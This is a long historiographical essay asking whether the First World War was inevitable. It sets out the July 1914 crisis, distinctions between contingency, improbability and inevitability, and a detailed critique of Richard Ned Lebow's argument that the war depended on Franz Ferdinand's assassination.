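# Was the First World War Inevitable? Contingency, Counterfactuals and the Improbable-War Argument

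## What happened in 1914 and what historians dispute

The First World War began in the summer of 1914 as a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Within six weeks of the murder that set off the crisis, five of Europe's six great powers were at war, and the fighting lasted until November 1918. Historians have argued about the causes for more than a century, and for much of that time the argument was about who was to blame. Whether the war had to happen is a separate question. A historian can hold the German government mainly responsible and still think that Europe could easily have escaped the war.

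### The powers and the quarrel

The six great powers were Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Russia. Germany and Austria-Hungary had been allies since 1879, and Italy joined them in 1882 to form the Triple Alliance. France and Russia became allies in 1894. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and contemporaries began to call the three countries the Triple Entente. But Britain had made no binding promise to fight beside France or Russia, so in July 1914 both sides had to guess what it would do.

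Serbia, a small kingdom on Austria-Hungary's southern border, had nearly doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913. Its government hoped to bring in more of the Serbs living outside its borders. Many of them lived under Austro-Hungarian rule, including some in Bosnia, annexed in 1908. Ministers in Vienna feared that Serbian agitation would break up their multi-ethnic empire. Russia's leaders saw their country as the protector of the Slav peoples, including the Serbs, so a Balkan quarrel could draw in both alliance blocs.

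### The July crisis

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in the Bosnian capital, Sarajevo. The five weeks of diplomacy that followed are known as the July crisis. Annika Mombauer writes in *July Crisis 1914* (2018), an article in the international encyclopedia of the war *1914-1918-online*, that members of a secret society of Serbian officers were behind the plot, but the Serbian government had not approved it.

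The chief of the Austro-Hungarian general staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, demanded war the next day. The foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, first wanted to know whether Germany would support Austria-Hungary. On 5 July an Austrian envoy arrived in Berlin, and Kaiser Wilhelm II promised full support even if that led to war with Russia, a promise historians call the "blank cheque". German leaders expected that within a few years Russia's army and railways would outgrow anything Germany could match. They thought they could win if Russia fought now, and that the Entente might break apart if Russia backed down. Starting a war now because you expect to be weaker later is called preventive war, and historians still disagree about how far that motive drove German policy.

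After receiving the promise, the Austro-Hungarian ministers met on 7 July and agreed, over the objections of the Hungarian prime minister István Tisza, to send Serbia demands so harsh that it would almost certainly refuse them. They waited to send the demands because many of their soldiers were on leave for the harvest and the French president was due in St Petersburg on a state visit that would end on 23 July. Berchtold did not want the French and Russian leaders to be together when the news arrived. So for nearly four weeks, before the final thirteen days, the crisis was almost entirely an Austrian and German affair, and the other governments had only rumours and scraps of intelligence.

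| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia an ultimatum with forty-eight hours to reply. |
| 24 July | Russian ministers advise Serbia not to resist an invasion, decide to ask Vienna for more time, and seek permission to mobilize if necessary. |
| 25 July | Serbia accepts almost all the demands. The Austro-Hungarian minister breaks off relations and leaves Belgrade. Russia decides on preparatory military measures, which begin on 26 July. |
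| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. |
| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilization. |
| 31 July | Germany demands that Russia stop, and asks France whether it will stay neutral. |
| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia. France and Germany order general mobilization. |
| 2 August | German troops enter Luxembourg. Germany demands free passage through Belgium. |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France. |
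| 4 August | German troops invade Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany. |

Mobilization meant calling up reservists and moving them by rail to the frontier. A quarrel in the east led at once to fighting in the west because Germany planned to defeat France first, by way of Belgium, and only then turn on Russia. Italy stayed neutral.

Several leaders hesitated or tried to stop the escalation. Wilhelm II read the Serbian reply and thought that every reason for war had gone. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, repeatedly proposed a conference. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, tried to restrain Vienna at the very end, but he acted too late and without his generals' backing. It is debatable how much chance of peace any of this offered. The historian Thomas Otte, whom Mombauer quotes, doubts that any Serbian reply, however conciliatory, could have been enough,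 because Vienna wanted war with Serbia. Mombauer writes that "a European war was not inevitable". She also thinks that every great-power government feared a major war was coming sooner or later, and that this fatalism helps to explain why none of them backed down.

### Inevitable, contingent, improbable

Much of the dispute turns on a few words that ordinary speech runs together.

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some past fact had been different. For example, if she had left the house five minutes earlier, she would have caught the train. Even historians who dislike such claims make them. As the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2009) points out, anyone who says that x caused y assumes that, other things being equal, y would not have occurred without x. Some counterfactuals are better than others. Yoav Tenembaum, in Perspectives on History (2015), counts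 it as counterfactual history to ask what would have happened if Princip had failed to kill the archduke, since he might well have failed, but as science fiction to suppose that a meteorite had landed on Princip a few minutes earlier.

A necessary condition is a factor without which an outcome would not have occurred. A charged battery is necessary for driving to work, but it is not sufficient, since the tank may be empty. Goertz and Levy (2005), in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, stress that calling a condition necessary also makes a counterfactual claim. Anyone who says the assassination was necessary for the war is also saying that there would have been no war without it. The same inference fails for a cause that is only sufficient, because another cause may produce the same outcome. If a man wears both a belt and braces, his trousers will stay up when he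 takes off the belt. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, and the diplomatic historian Paul Schroeder applied the word to the First World War.

Accounts of 1914 usually distinguish two kinds of cause. An underlying cause is a lasting condition, such as an alliance or a rivalry, that makes war possible or likely. A catalyst, or trigger, is the event that turns underlying causes into war. The window is the period during which, given the underlying causes, a suitable catalyst would lead to war. If a kitchen has a gas leak, the leak is the underlying cause, a struck match is the catalyst, and the window lasts until someone airs the room.

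An outcome is contingent to the degree that small, plausible changes in earlier events would have prevented it. Yemima Ben-Menahem's *Historical Contingency* (1997) likewise treats contingency as rising with sensitivity to initial conditions, and distinguishes it from chance. If a couple met only because one of them missed a bus, every step from the missed bus to the wedding may have had a cause, but the marriage was still contingent because an earlier alarm would have prevented it.

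Inevitability lies at the other end of that scale. To call an outcome inevitable is to claim that, from a stated date, an outcome of a stated kind would have happened despite any plausible change to events. An ice cube on a warm kitchen table, for example, will melt wherever it sits. In *History lessons*, the psychologist Trevor Harley (2013) asks whether history can also reach much the same result from different starting points. He uses the origins of the First World War as his main example and thinks that in some circumstances it can.

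An outcome is improbable if it had a low chance of happening, as judged beforehand. For example, a person who buys one raffle ticket out of a thousand will probably not win.

"Improbable" and "contingent" mean different things, and arguments about 1914 go wrong when people confuse them. A bank's auditors might put its chance of failing this year at one in a hundred because they do not know that half its loans are worthless. If the bank then fails, the failure was improbable on the auditors' evidence, but it did not depend on any single detail, because any of a dozen pieces of bad news would have started a run on the bank. A strong football team might be given four chances in five of beating a weak one by the bookmakers, and then win with a penalty in the last minute. That win was likely from the start, but it still depended on which way the goalkeeper dived.

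If diplomats and bankers expected a quiet summer in 1914, that is some reason to think the war was improbable. It does not follow that Franz Ferdinand's survival would have prevented it, because the diplomats may have missed the danger. How narrowly Princip succeeded matters to whether the war that broke out in August was contingent, but it has little bearing on whether Europe was likely to fight a great war at some point.

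### Which war, and judged from when

Tenembaum recalls a professor who had no patience with questions about Princip missing his target, because he thought the war would have erupted sooner or later anyway. Princip himself is said to have given a similar answer in prison, that Germany would have found another excuse if he had not acted. Both were saying that a war would have come eventually, which doesn't settle whether it would have come in August 1914. It is quite possible that without the assassination war would not have broken out that month but would have in 1916.

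These claims are easier to keep apart if "this war" means the war that began in late July and early August 1914, and "some great war" means any war between the great powers within a few years of that date, say before 1920. Suppose, for illustration, that from 1914 onwards the chance of a great-power war breaking out was one in ten each year. War in 1914 was then improbable, but the chance of at least one such war in the six years before 1920 was 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. One historian could therefore call this war improbable and another call some great war quite likely, even if they agreed about the yearly risk.

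Mykola Bakaiev, in a thesis at Central European University, links how overdetermined an event is to how specifically it is described. Many chains of events would count as "some great war", so removing one may leave others that would also count. Far fewer would count as "a war that Austria-Hungary began against Serbia on 28 July 1914".

The event in question can also be defined more narrowly than "this war". When people ask whether the catastrophe was inevitable, much of what they have in mind is its scale and outcome: four years of fighting, British and later American armies in France, and the fall of four empires. These required more than the outbreak of a war. In a volume he edited with Goertz, Levy separates a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, a continental war and a world war, and looks for the necessary conditions of each. German support for Austria-Hungary was necessary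 for any war in 1914, and Russian intervention was necessary for a continental one. Levy also argues that German leaders would not have taken the risk at all if they had not assumed that Britain would stay out in the early stages. That assumption was wrong but not absurd. Mombauer relates that the British cabinet was divided, and that most of its members were unwilling to fight over Serbia until the German army entered Belgium. The historian Niall Ferguson has argued that if Britain had stood aside, Germany would have won a limited continental war. Whether or not he is right about the result, a war without Britain would have been different from the one people remember.

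A claim of inevitability also needs a date, because almost everything is inevitable a moment before it happens but very little is inevitable a century earlier.

Some accounts begin in 1871, when the German states had defeated France and formed an empire. William Mulligan's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (1914-1918-online, 2016) attributes this starting point to the way diplomatic papers were published. Between the wars, the editors of the German and French governments' collections started with the aftermath of the Franco-Prussian War, and historians who worked through the volumes in order came away with a story of decades of rivalry that would probably end in war. But neither of the 1914 blocs existed in 1871, so to claim that war was inevitable from that date is to claim that no plausible diplomacy in forty-three years could have aligned the powers differently.

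By the end of 1908 the blocs were in place and Austria-Hungary had annexed Bosnia. But crises in 1908–09, 1911 and 1912–13 all passed without a war between the great powers, which is a problem for the view that war was inevitable from 1908. Levy and Vasquez argue in *The Outbreak of the First World War* that if the factors said to have overdetermined war in 1914 had been in place for years, they should have produced it in one of the earlier crises. This is a good objection to the claim that those factors were sufficient by themselves. It counts less against the weaker claim that each crisis carried a serious risk of war, because three such crises can easily pass without one.

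On 27 June 1914, the day before the assassination, the outlook was fairly good. Otte writes in *July Crisis* that the short-term indicators pointed towards peace and that relations between the great powers seemed relatively free of friction, at least compared with the years before. The war that followed looks improbable from that date, whether or not a great war was likely in the longer run.

By the evening of 30 July, Austria-Hungary had been at war for two days and Russia had ordered general mobilization. The case for inevitability is strongest at this point, and even MacMillan (2014), in *Was World War I Inevitable?*, a lecture that argues against inevitability, claims only that peace was possible until very late in July. Yet some things were still undecided. On 1 August a misunderstanding by the German ambassador in London raised hopes that Britain would stay neutral, and leaders in Berlin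 tried at the last minute to change the deployment plan and send their troops only to the east. A historian can therefore consistently think that a continental war may have been all but certain by 30 July, that the world war was not, and that neither was all but certain on 27 June.

### Where the positions part

Lebow holds that the war was contingent on the assassination, and that without it Germany would quite likely have stayed at peace until 1917, when it could no longer have fought on two fronts. Holger Afflerbach and several contributors to *An Improbable War?*, the volume he edited with David Stevenson, make a different claim, that a great war ran against the trend of its time. On the other side, Schroeder argues that the rules the powers followed in their policy made war very hard to avoid, the political scientist William Thompson points to the number of rivalries that had become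 entangled by 1914, and Fritz Fischer and John Röhl stress the intentions of Germany's leaders. Otte and MacMillan mainly emphasize the choices a few people made in the July crisis. Historians dispute whether another crisis would have set off the war if Franz Ferdinand had lived. Lebow thinks Germany's opportunity to fight was about to end, whereas Levy replies that German leaders could see this and would have found another pretext in time. Historians also differ over whether people's surprise in 1914 is evidence that the war was improbable or only that they misjudged their situation. All of them argue with hindsight and rely on counterfactuals that nobody can test directly.

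## Lebow's argument that the war depended on the assassination

Lebow (2000), in *Contingency, Catalysts, and International System Change*, argued that the First World War depended on an assassination that very nearly failed, and that it only looks overdetermined. He reworked the article as a chapter for Goertz and Levy's edited volume on necessary conditions, and returned to the subject in two books. *Forbidden Fruit* (2010) discusses 1914 alongside the end of the Cold War and develops rules for counterfactual arguments. *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!* (2014) describes two alternative twentieth centuries, one better and one worse, that might have followed if the archduke had survived. Lebow's main opponents are political scientists who explain wars by lasting features of the state system, such as alliances or the balance of power. Many of their theories rely on 1914 as an example. Lebow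 wrote in 2009 that if the war was contingent, so are some of our basic assumptions about how politics works.

His argument has five premises:

1. A great-power war in 1914 required three governments to be in an unusual frame of mind at once. Leaders in Berlin had to be willing to risk war, leaders in Vienna had to want to destroy Serbia, and leaders in St Petersburg had to refuse to back down.
2. Largely separate causes brought each government to that point, and it was a coincidence that they got there together.
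3. Even then the leaders needed a catalyst, and very few events other than the murder of Franz Ferdinand could have served.
4. The murder could easily have failed.
5. If peace had lasted until about 1917, the underlying causes would have changed in ways that made war less likely.

If the First World War could not have happened without the assassination, and the assassination could easily have failed, then the war was contingent. But another great war might still have followed a year or two later, so Lebow also needs the claim about 1917.

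Lebow agrees with his opponents that most of the causes usually listed made Europe prone to conflict. He also accepts the account of July 1914 that was dominant by the 1990s, in which Austria-Hungary used the assassination as a pretext for war with Serbia and Germany encouraged it. In this account, Bethmann Hollweg did not intend to start a European war but accepted the risk of one, because he thought it was coming anyway and that Germany's chances were getting worse every year. But Lebow rejects the historian F. H. Hinsley's further claim that if Sarajevo had not led to a great war, some other crisis soon would have.

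### A house fire

Lebow compares the outbreak of war to a house fire. During the holidays, a family follows a neighbourhood custom by putting a lighted candle on the window sill, then goes out. The window frame has warped, so a draught blows the curtain into the flame. The smoke alarm has a dead battery, so it does not alert the fire brigade. The house would have survived if the window had fitted properly, the owners had stayed at home or someone had changed the battery, but the insurance investigator blames the candle. Lebow calls this pattern a confluence, in which separate chains of causes produce an outcome only when they coincide.

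Other outcomes can be reached by many paths. Everyone dies eventually, because escaping one cause of death leaves all the others. To judge where an outcome falls between these extremes, Lebow uses what he calls minimal rewrites, counterfactuals that change one small thing which could easily have gone otherwise. An outcome is more contingent when fewer rewrites are needed to prevent it, when more alternative rewrites would work, and when they come closer in time to the event. The house fire is highly contingent by all these measures, since any one of several trivial changes that evening would have prevented it.

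If the owners had blown out the candle, the house would still have had a warped window and a dead alarm the following December. Whether it burned down then would depend on whether anyone had repaired them. Lebow likewise has to show that, without the assassination, the conditions that left Europe vulnerable to war were likely to have eased after 1914.

### Three chains of causes

The first of Lebow's causal chains began with Germany's position between France and Russia. Under the Schlieffen Plan, Germany would defeat France before turning on Russia, which could work only if Russia mobilized slowly. But Russia was industrializing, and French money was paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the frontier sooner. The German general staff expected that by 1916 or 1917 Germany would no longer be able to defeat its enemies one at a time. Its chief, Helmuth von Moltke, had pushed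 for war almost since his appointment because he wanted to fight while Germany could still win.

Austria-Hungary's troubles came from the Balkans, and Lebow traces them to the rapid decline of the Ottoman Empire. In September 1911 Italy occupied Tripoli, in what is now Libya, starting a war with the Ottomans. Serbia, Bulgaria and Greece took the opportunity to attack as well, and to almost everyone's surprise drove the Ottomans out of nearly all their European territory. With Russian backing, the enlarged Serbia then tried to organize a Balkan alliance against Austria-Hungary and stir up unrest among the empire's Slavs. Influential people in Vienna began to see war with Serbia as a solution.

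Russia's leaders had suffered a run of humiliations. They lost a war against Japan in 1904–05, faced a revolution in 1905, and had to accept Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia in 1909. The middle class was turning against the regime, and the revolutionary movement was growing. Another foreign policy defeat looked dangerous to the leaders both abroad and at home.

Lebow thinks that better decisions could have prevented each of these chains. Bismarck might have talked Wilhelm I out of annexing Alsace-Lorraine after the war of 1870–71, and France and Germany might not have become lasting enemies. Bismarck's successors might have managed relations with Russia well enough to keep it from allying with France. A more far-sighted foreign minister than Alois von Aehrenthal might have decided against annexing Bosnia in 1908. But these are much larger changes than a driver missing a turning, and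 their effects are harder to trace. Lebow says he lacks the space to work through such changes, so his case rests mainly on how the chains met.

Lebow calls the way these causes combined "nonlinear", meaning that the effect of one depended on the state of another. The Russian railways are his best example. French leaders helped pay for them because they thought a growing fear of a two-front war would make Germany more cautious. But the German plan depended on Russia mobilizing slowly, so the railways instead gave the German generals a reason to fight soon.

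### A coincidence of timing

For years these pressures did not lead to war. Lebow argues that they led to war only after leaders in each capital came to see their situation differently. He calls these changes "gestalt shifts", a term from psychology for a sudden change in perception, as when someone looking at a drawing of a duck suddenly sees a rabbit.

In Russia the shift followed the Bosnian humiliation of 1909, after which its leaders resolved not to back down again. Cabinet changes in 1914 strengthened that resolve. In Vienna the shift came much later. In June 1914 Berchtold was starting a diplomatic campaign to stop Austria-Hungary's decline in the Balkans, and nobody involved was talking of war. A few weeks later he and the emperor, Franz Josef, saw no alternative to war. In Berlin, chancellors had refused the generals' demands for war in 1905 and 1912. By July 1914 Bethmann Hollweg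 was ready to risk war in the hope of a diplomatic triumph that might break up the Franco-Russian alliance.

These governments did not understand how much the others' positions had changed. The Kaiser and his chancellor expected Russia to give way as it had in 1909. The Serbs and Russians, who knew nothing of the changes in Vienna and Berlin, acted in ways that made the Austrians and Germans feel more insecure.

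Lebow sums up the model as A*B*C, where A is Germany's security problem, B is Austria-Hungary's, and C is Russia's willingness to risk war for Serbia. War required all three, so the formula can be read as a product that is zero if any factor is zero. The three also had to coincide after the shifts in outlook and before conditions changed again. If the Austrian and German shifts had been as little as two years apart, Lebow argues, either Austrian leaders would have been less intent on destroying Serbia or German leaders less willing to encourage them. Many Italians had opposed the occupation of Tripoli, and without it the Balkan Wars would not have started when they did, and Serbia would have become a threat later or not at all. If the Balkan Wars had come a few years earlier, the Kaiser and the chancellor would probably have held Austria-Hungary back.

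This is partly persuasive, but the chains were less independent than the model suggests. Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia both embittered Serbia and humiliated Russia. German leaders were willing to fight partly because they could see their ally weakening. William Thompson, in his reply to Lebow, counts at least five interacting chains. Lebow himself also says that the assassination was the catalyst for the shifts in both Vienna and Berlin. If one event caused both, it is not surprising that they came together. The war then depends even more on the assassination, but less of the timing is a coincidence. The remaining coincidence is that the Balkan threat to Austria-Hungary and the Russian threat to Germany were both acute when Princip fired.

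A coincidence of this kind need not have been improbable either. Suppose, for illustration, that each ally would be ready for war during one two-year period in a given decade, and that the two periods fell at random. Each period could begin at any point in the first eight years, and the two would overlap unless they began at least two years apart. The chance of no overlap is (6/8)², or about 56 per cent, so they would overlap about 44 per cent of the time. The timing could easily have been different, which is enough for Lebow's claim that the war was contingent, but it doesn't follow that war was improbable.

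### What the assassination changed in Vienna and Berlin

Lebow disputes the popular image of the Europe of 1914 as dry kindling waiting for a spark, which suggests that sparks are common and much alike. His counterexample begins with the Vietcong attack on an American barracks at Pleiku, South Vietnam, in February 1965. McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, used the attack to urge the sustained bombing of North Vietnam. He later said that he thought of Pleikus as streetcars, because he could rely on another one coming along. Lebow replies that a pretext doesn't always come along. In a lump of uranium, so many atoms are decaying at any moment that some neutron is certain to start the chain reaction, but international politics has only a few actors, and a suitable event may not occur before conditions change.

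Lebow also distinguishes between leaders who have already decided on war and want an excuse, and leaders whose minds are changed by the catalyst. Hitler in 1939 and Johnson in 1964 wanted an excuse, and they invented one when their opponents failed to supply it. Lebow argues that in 1914 the murders made leaders in Vienna and Berlin willing to take risks they had previously refused. Much of the dispute about his argument is over whether he is right about the Germans.

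Lebow finds six ways the murders changed the situation, and thinks all six were probably necessary for the decisions that followed. First, the murders were a political challenge to Austria-Hungary. Officials who had not been calling for war now argued that failing to answer the murder of the heir to the throne would ruin the empire's standing as a great power and encourage its enemies at home and abroad. The murders also offended both emperors personally. Franz Josef was outraged at an attack on his dynasty. Wilhelm II had regarded Franz Ferdinand as a friend and had spent time with him only two weeks before, and he wanted Austria-Hungary to show that nobody could kill legitimate rulers with impunity. The murders also removed Franz Ferdinand himself, the most important opponent of war in Vienna.

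The remaining effects were in Berlin, where Lebow suggests the assassination may have changed Bethmann Hollweg's mind. German leaders thought little of the Austro-Hungarian army, but they dreaded their ally's decline because Russia could then concentrate all its forces against Germany. If Austria-Hungary did nothing about the murder of its heir, it might no longer count as a great power. This explanation is plausible, though Lebow says only that it "may well have been" so, and the support he cites is an email from the historian Konrad Jarausch.

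The assassination also helped Bethmann Hollweg to win over the Social Democrats, the largest and best organized workers' party in Europe. He thought that a European war would topple more thrones than it would prop up, and he was not prepared to fight one without the party's support. In February 1913 Moltke had discouraged Conrad from attacking Serbia because the German people would not support a war that Austria-Hungary had provoked against an enemy who seemed ready to compromise. After Sarajevo, even German workers sympathized with Austria-Hungary, and on 4 August the Social Democrats voted to fund the war. But they probably did so less because of the murder than because they detested the tsarist regime and Bethmann Hollweg had taken care to present Germany as the innocent target of Russian aggression. A different crisis in which Russia mobilized first might have won him their support nearly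 as well.

Lastly, the crisis allowed the Kaiser and the chancellor to approach war by small steps. Lebow thinks neither man could have brought himself to start a European war openly. Admiral Tirpitz observed that Wilhelm talked freely about his famous ancestors when he saw no danger to peace, but became extremely cautious when he thought a moment was critical. Bethmann Hollweg was a fatalist who hated war and felt powerless against the view that it was necessary. In early July, the Austrian envoy, Alexander Hoyos, asked only that Germany back Austria-Hungary if Russia threatened to intervene. The two men thought Russia would stay out, so they did not have to choose between peace and war. By the time exaggerated reports of Russian mobilization arrived at the end of the month, they could tell themselves that they were reacting to Russia.

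It would be hard to show that each of these effects was necessary for war that summer. But if even one was, and nothing else was likely to produce it in time, then this war depended on the assassination.

The Washington Free Beacon's *War and Responsibility* concludes that the assassination mattered so much because Austria-Hungary, with full German support, chose to exploit it. It cites the historians Gordon Martel and James Joll, who point out that radicals of the period often turned to assassination and that no earlier case in living memory had caused a major international crisis. This conclusion is compatible with most of what Lebow says about Vienna, because a government that chose to exploit the murder could still have been unwilling to go to war without it. It is harder to reconcile with his picture of German leaders drifting into a war they could not have faced directly.

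### Franz Ferdinand's opposition to war

The best supported of the six effects is the removal of Franz Ferdinand from the debate in Vienna. His views on defence carried almost as much weight as the emperor's. He was the heir to the throne and Inspector General of the armed forces, he knew a lot about military affairs, and he had many contacts among the officers.

Franz Ferdinand wanted more Austrian influence in the Balkans, and he was not a pacifist. But during the Balkan Wars he came to oppose any policy that risked war with Russia, and he was convinced that an attack on Serbia would bring Russia in. He took the Russian army more seriously than the war minister or the chief of staff did. He thought the Austro-Hungarian army was not ready, Italy would desert the Triple Alliance, and Germany might find a reason to stand aside. He also hoped to revive solidarity between the conservative monarchies,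 and cultivated good relations with Tsar Nicholas II. Above all, he intended to reorganize the empire once he came to the throne, and a war would have made that impossible.

Some of the evidence for Franz Ferdinand's views was published long after his death. His warning that a war between Austria and Russia would end with the overthrow of the Romanovs, the Habsburgs or both comes from a 1955 book, and a similar remark to his wife comes from a 1943 book. The record of decisions is firmer. Austria-Hungary considered war with Serbia in December 1912, the spring of 1913 and October 1913, and decided against it each time. Franz Ferdinand was alive on all three occasions, but he had been killed by the time it chose war in July 1914. He was not the only restraint, though. Lebow himself says that political leaders in both Vienna and Berlin thought war too risky in 1912 and 1913 and did not yet feel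 threatened enough to take the chance.

Franz Ferdinand's death left very little opposition to war. By 4 July, according to Williamson (1993) in *Confrontation with Serbia*, every senior policymaker except Tisza was ready to consider it. Levy and Mulligan (2021) agree with Lebow that the assassination was more than a pretext, because it eliminated the most powerful and effective advocate of peace in Vienna. They consider this part of the reason the July 1914 crisis led to a great-power war when earlier crises had not, although Levy disagrees with Lebow about what would have happened after 1914.

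Franz Ferdinand opposed war, but he was thinking of promoting a general who favoured it, which complicates Lebow's argument. He had fallen out with Conrad, the chief of the general staff, and wanted to replace him, probably with Oskar Potiorek, the general who governed Bosnia. Lebow counts Potiorek as a member of the war party.

### Sarajevo on 28 June

The archduke went to Bosnia for the army's summer manoeuvres. After reports reached Vienna that Sarajevo was dangerous, he looked into postponing the trip, apparently with the emperor's encouragement. When the high command went ahead with the manoeuvres, he decided that he had to attend as Inspector General. Josip Sunarić, a leader of the Bosnian parliament, urged General Potiorek to call off the visit because the local population was so hostile. On the evening of 27 June the archduke's chamberlain advised him to skip Sarajevo, but Potiorek's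 aide, Lieutenant-Colonel Erik von Merizzi, persuaded him that cancelling would be a rebuke to the general.

Security was poor. Six specially trained officers should have travelled in the first car, but their chief set off with three local policemen instead. As the cars drove along the Appel Quay, beside the river, a young man asked a policeman which car was carrying the archduke and then threw a bomb at it. The driver saw it coming and accelerated. The bomb landed on the folded roof, rolled off and exploded under the car behind, wounding Merizzi and another officer.

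Franz Ferdinand dismissed the attack as madness and went on to the city hall. After the ceremony he asked Potiorek whether more attacks were likely, and Potiorek recommended a different route. Others in the party wanted him to leave Sarajevo at once, but he insisted on first going to the military hospital to see Merizzi, who the day before had talked him out of cancelling. The cars drove back along the quay at high speed, but the first one turned by mistake into Franz Josef Street and the next followed. The archduke's driver was turning after them when Potiorek ordered him to stop, back up and continue along the quay. Princip was standing at the corner. A policeman reached for his hand as he drew his revolver, but an accomplice struck the policeman, and Princip fired twice at point-blank range, killing the archduke and his wife, Sophie.

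Lebow picks out several minimal rewrites, any one of which would probably have saved them:

- Princip obeys the order to abandon the plot, which the conspirators in Belgrade had sent him.
- The Austrian authorities in Bosnia take as much trouble over security as they did over the menus and music for the banquets.
- Franz Ferdinand cancels the trip because of the warnings and his wife's fears.
- He leaves Sarajevo straight after the ceremony at the city hall.
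- The cars keep to the quay and race past Princip.

The Washington Times (2014) lists other ways the assassination could have failed, taken from Lebow's *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!*: the pistol might have jammed, Princip's arm might have been unsteady, or the driver might have kept going after the wrong turn. In a passage from the same book, quoted in Meynell's *The Uncertainties of Contingency*, Lebow says that what happened seems less believable than the alternatives, because most royal processions keep to their routes and most bodyguards would have rushed the couple to safety after the first bomb.

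The list makes a strong case that the murder was contingent, although the point about routes is weaker than it sounds. By Lebow's own account, Potiorek had changed the route at the city hall, so the drivers strayed from a very new plan. Almost any sequence of events sounds incredible if told in enough detail, so it doesn't mean much that this one does. The case depends on how many of the other ways the day could have gone would have left the archduke alive. Most of them probably would have, since he escaped one attack that morning and had several chances to avoid the next.

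### No attack, a failed attack and a different victim

"If Franz Ferdinand had lived" can mean at least three different things, and they would have changed different parts of the story.

Suppose first that the archduke had stayed away from Sarajevo. None of the six effects would have occurred, and Berchtold would have continued his diplomatic campaign. Lebow concludes that there would have been no war in the summer of 1914. He considers whether any of the other powers would have started one. Britain was content with the existing order and preoccupied with Ireland. France wanted Alsace-Lorraine back, but it had been on the defensive since 1871 and knew that Britain would help only if Germany attacked. Italy's alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary restrained it, and the Ottoman Empire was too weak to challenge anyone. Russia wanted more influence in the Balkans without a war, while Serbia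 was occupied with its new subjects in Macedonia. Lebow quotes a remark made in 1910 by the German foreign minister, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, that if Germany did not conjure up a war, nobody else would. That still leaves Germany, the country that matters most here.

The quarrel over Serbia would also have continued. In his Times Higher Education review of *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!*, Richard Evans describes the assassination as one episode in a longer conflict that could well have deepened even if the archduke had survived. The people behind the plot would still have been at large. According to The Washington Free Beacon, their network had tried to kill the governor of Bosnia six months earlier, and others could easily have replaced Princip and his companions. Another attempt on somebody was therefore quite likely, though another opportunity to kill the heir to the throne was much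 less so.

A failed attack is even easier to imagine, because one took place that morning. The archduke survived the bomb on the quay, and he would have escaped the later shooting if he had then left town. Lebow thinks a failed attempt might even have done Europe some good. Colonel Dragutin Dimitrijević, known as Apis, had supplied the plotters with weapons. He did not expect the murder to lead to war with Austria-Hungary, and he tried to call it off once he decided that it would not strengthen him against Serbia's civilian government. The prime minister, Nikola Pašić, knew about the preparations but felt able to give the Austrians only veiled warnings. After a failed attempt, Pašić might have brought Apis under control, as he did in the summer of 1915. Apis later went on trial and was executed in 1917.

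But a failed attack would also have given Conrad a grievance to exploit. Investigators could still have traced the weapons to Serbia, and the bomb had put two officers in hospital. The effect on Vienna would have depended largely on Franz Ferdinand, who would have been alive to argue against war and had at first treated the bomb as the work of a madman.

In Samuel Williamson's counterfactual, the assassin kills Potiorek, the governor, instead of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. The two men were in the same car, so a small change of aim would have been enough. Austria-Hungary would still have had a reason to be angry with Serbia, but the war party would have lost a member, and Franz Ferdinand would have helped to decide on the response. He and Tisza disliked each other and disagreed about nearly everything else, so if both had urged moderation, their advice would have carried unusual weight. Berchtold,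 whom Lebow considers a weak personality, would probably have been cautious too, and Franz Josef would probably have sided with them against Conrad. Hoyos would not have gone to Berlin to ask for backing in a war. Franz Ferdinand, as Wilhelm's friend, would have handled the contacts with Germany and sought a diplomatic solution.

This case is the most informative of the three because it comes closest to isolating the effect of removing Franz Ferdinand from the debate. Without an attack, Austria-Hungary would have had no new provocation, so peace in July 1914 would not be very surprising, whereas with Potiorek dead the provocation would remain and peace would depend on who was left to respond to it. Lebow says only that the change of victim "might have been enough". David Stevenson has also judged that war would have been much less likely with the archduke alive and urging restraint. Both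 must assume that Franz Ferdinand would still have urged restraint after seeing Serbian-armed assassins kill the man beside him, perhaps with his wife in the line of fire.

### Until 1917

Finally, Lebow claims that the window would have closed by about 1917, once the German war plan had become unworkable. Germany's alternatives were poor. Schlieffen had considered a direct attack on France across the Meuse and Moselle in 1894, but quickly gave it up because of the terrain and the French forts. An offensive in Poland was possible, but the Russians could have retreated into their vast hinterland and denied Germany a decisive victory. There was no money for a much larger army. Lebow concludes that Moltke or his successor would have had to abandon the Schlieffen plan and might have adopted a defensive strategy on both fronts. The generals would then have had no reason for preventive war, and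 if they feared Russia enough, they might even have become a force for peace.

Lebow also expects that Russia and Austria-Hungary would have changed if war had not come in 1914. Some historians think that Russia was close to revolution that year and that the war delayed it. A Russia in turmoil could not have pursued an aggressive policy in the Balkans. Franz Josef died in 1916, and if Franz Ferdinand had succeeded him, the new emperor would have tried to reduce Hungary's power, probably starting with universal suffrage there. The Hungarian elite would have resisted, perhaps to the point of civil war, and Vienna would have been in no position to attack Serbia.

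These forecasts are in some tension with his account of 1914, in which domestic weakness made governments more dangerous. Russian leaders refused to back down partly because they feared unrest at home, and Austrian leaders turned on Serbia partly because they feared for the unity of the empire. Domestic trouble could have kept the peace after 1914 only if it had become so serious that these governments could not fight at all. The military argument about Germany is stronger.

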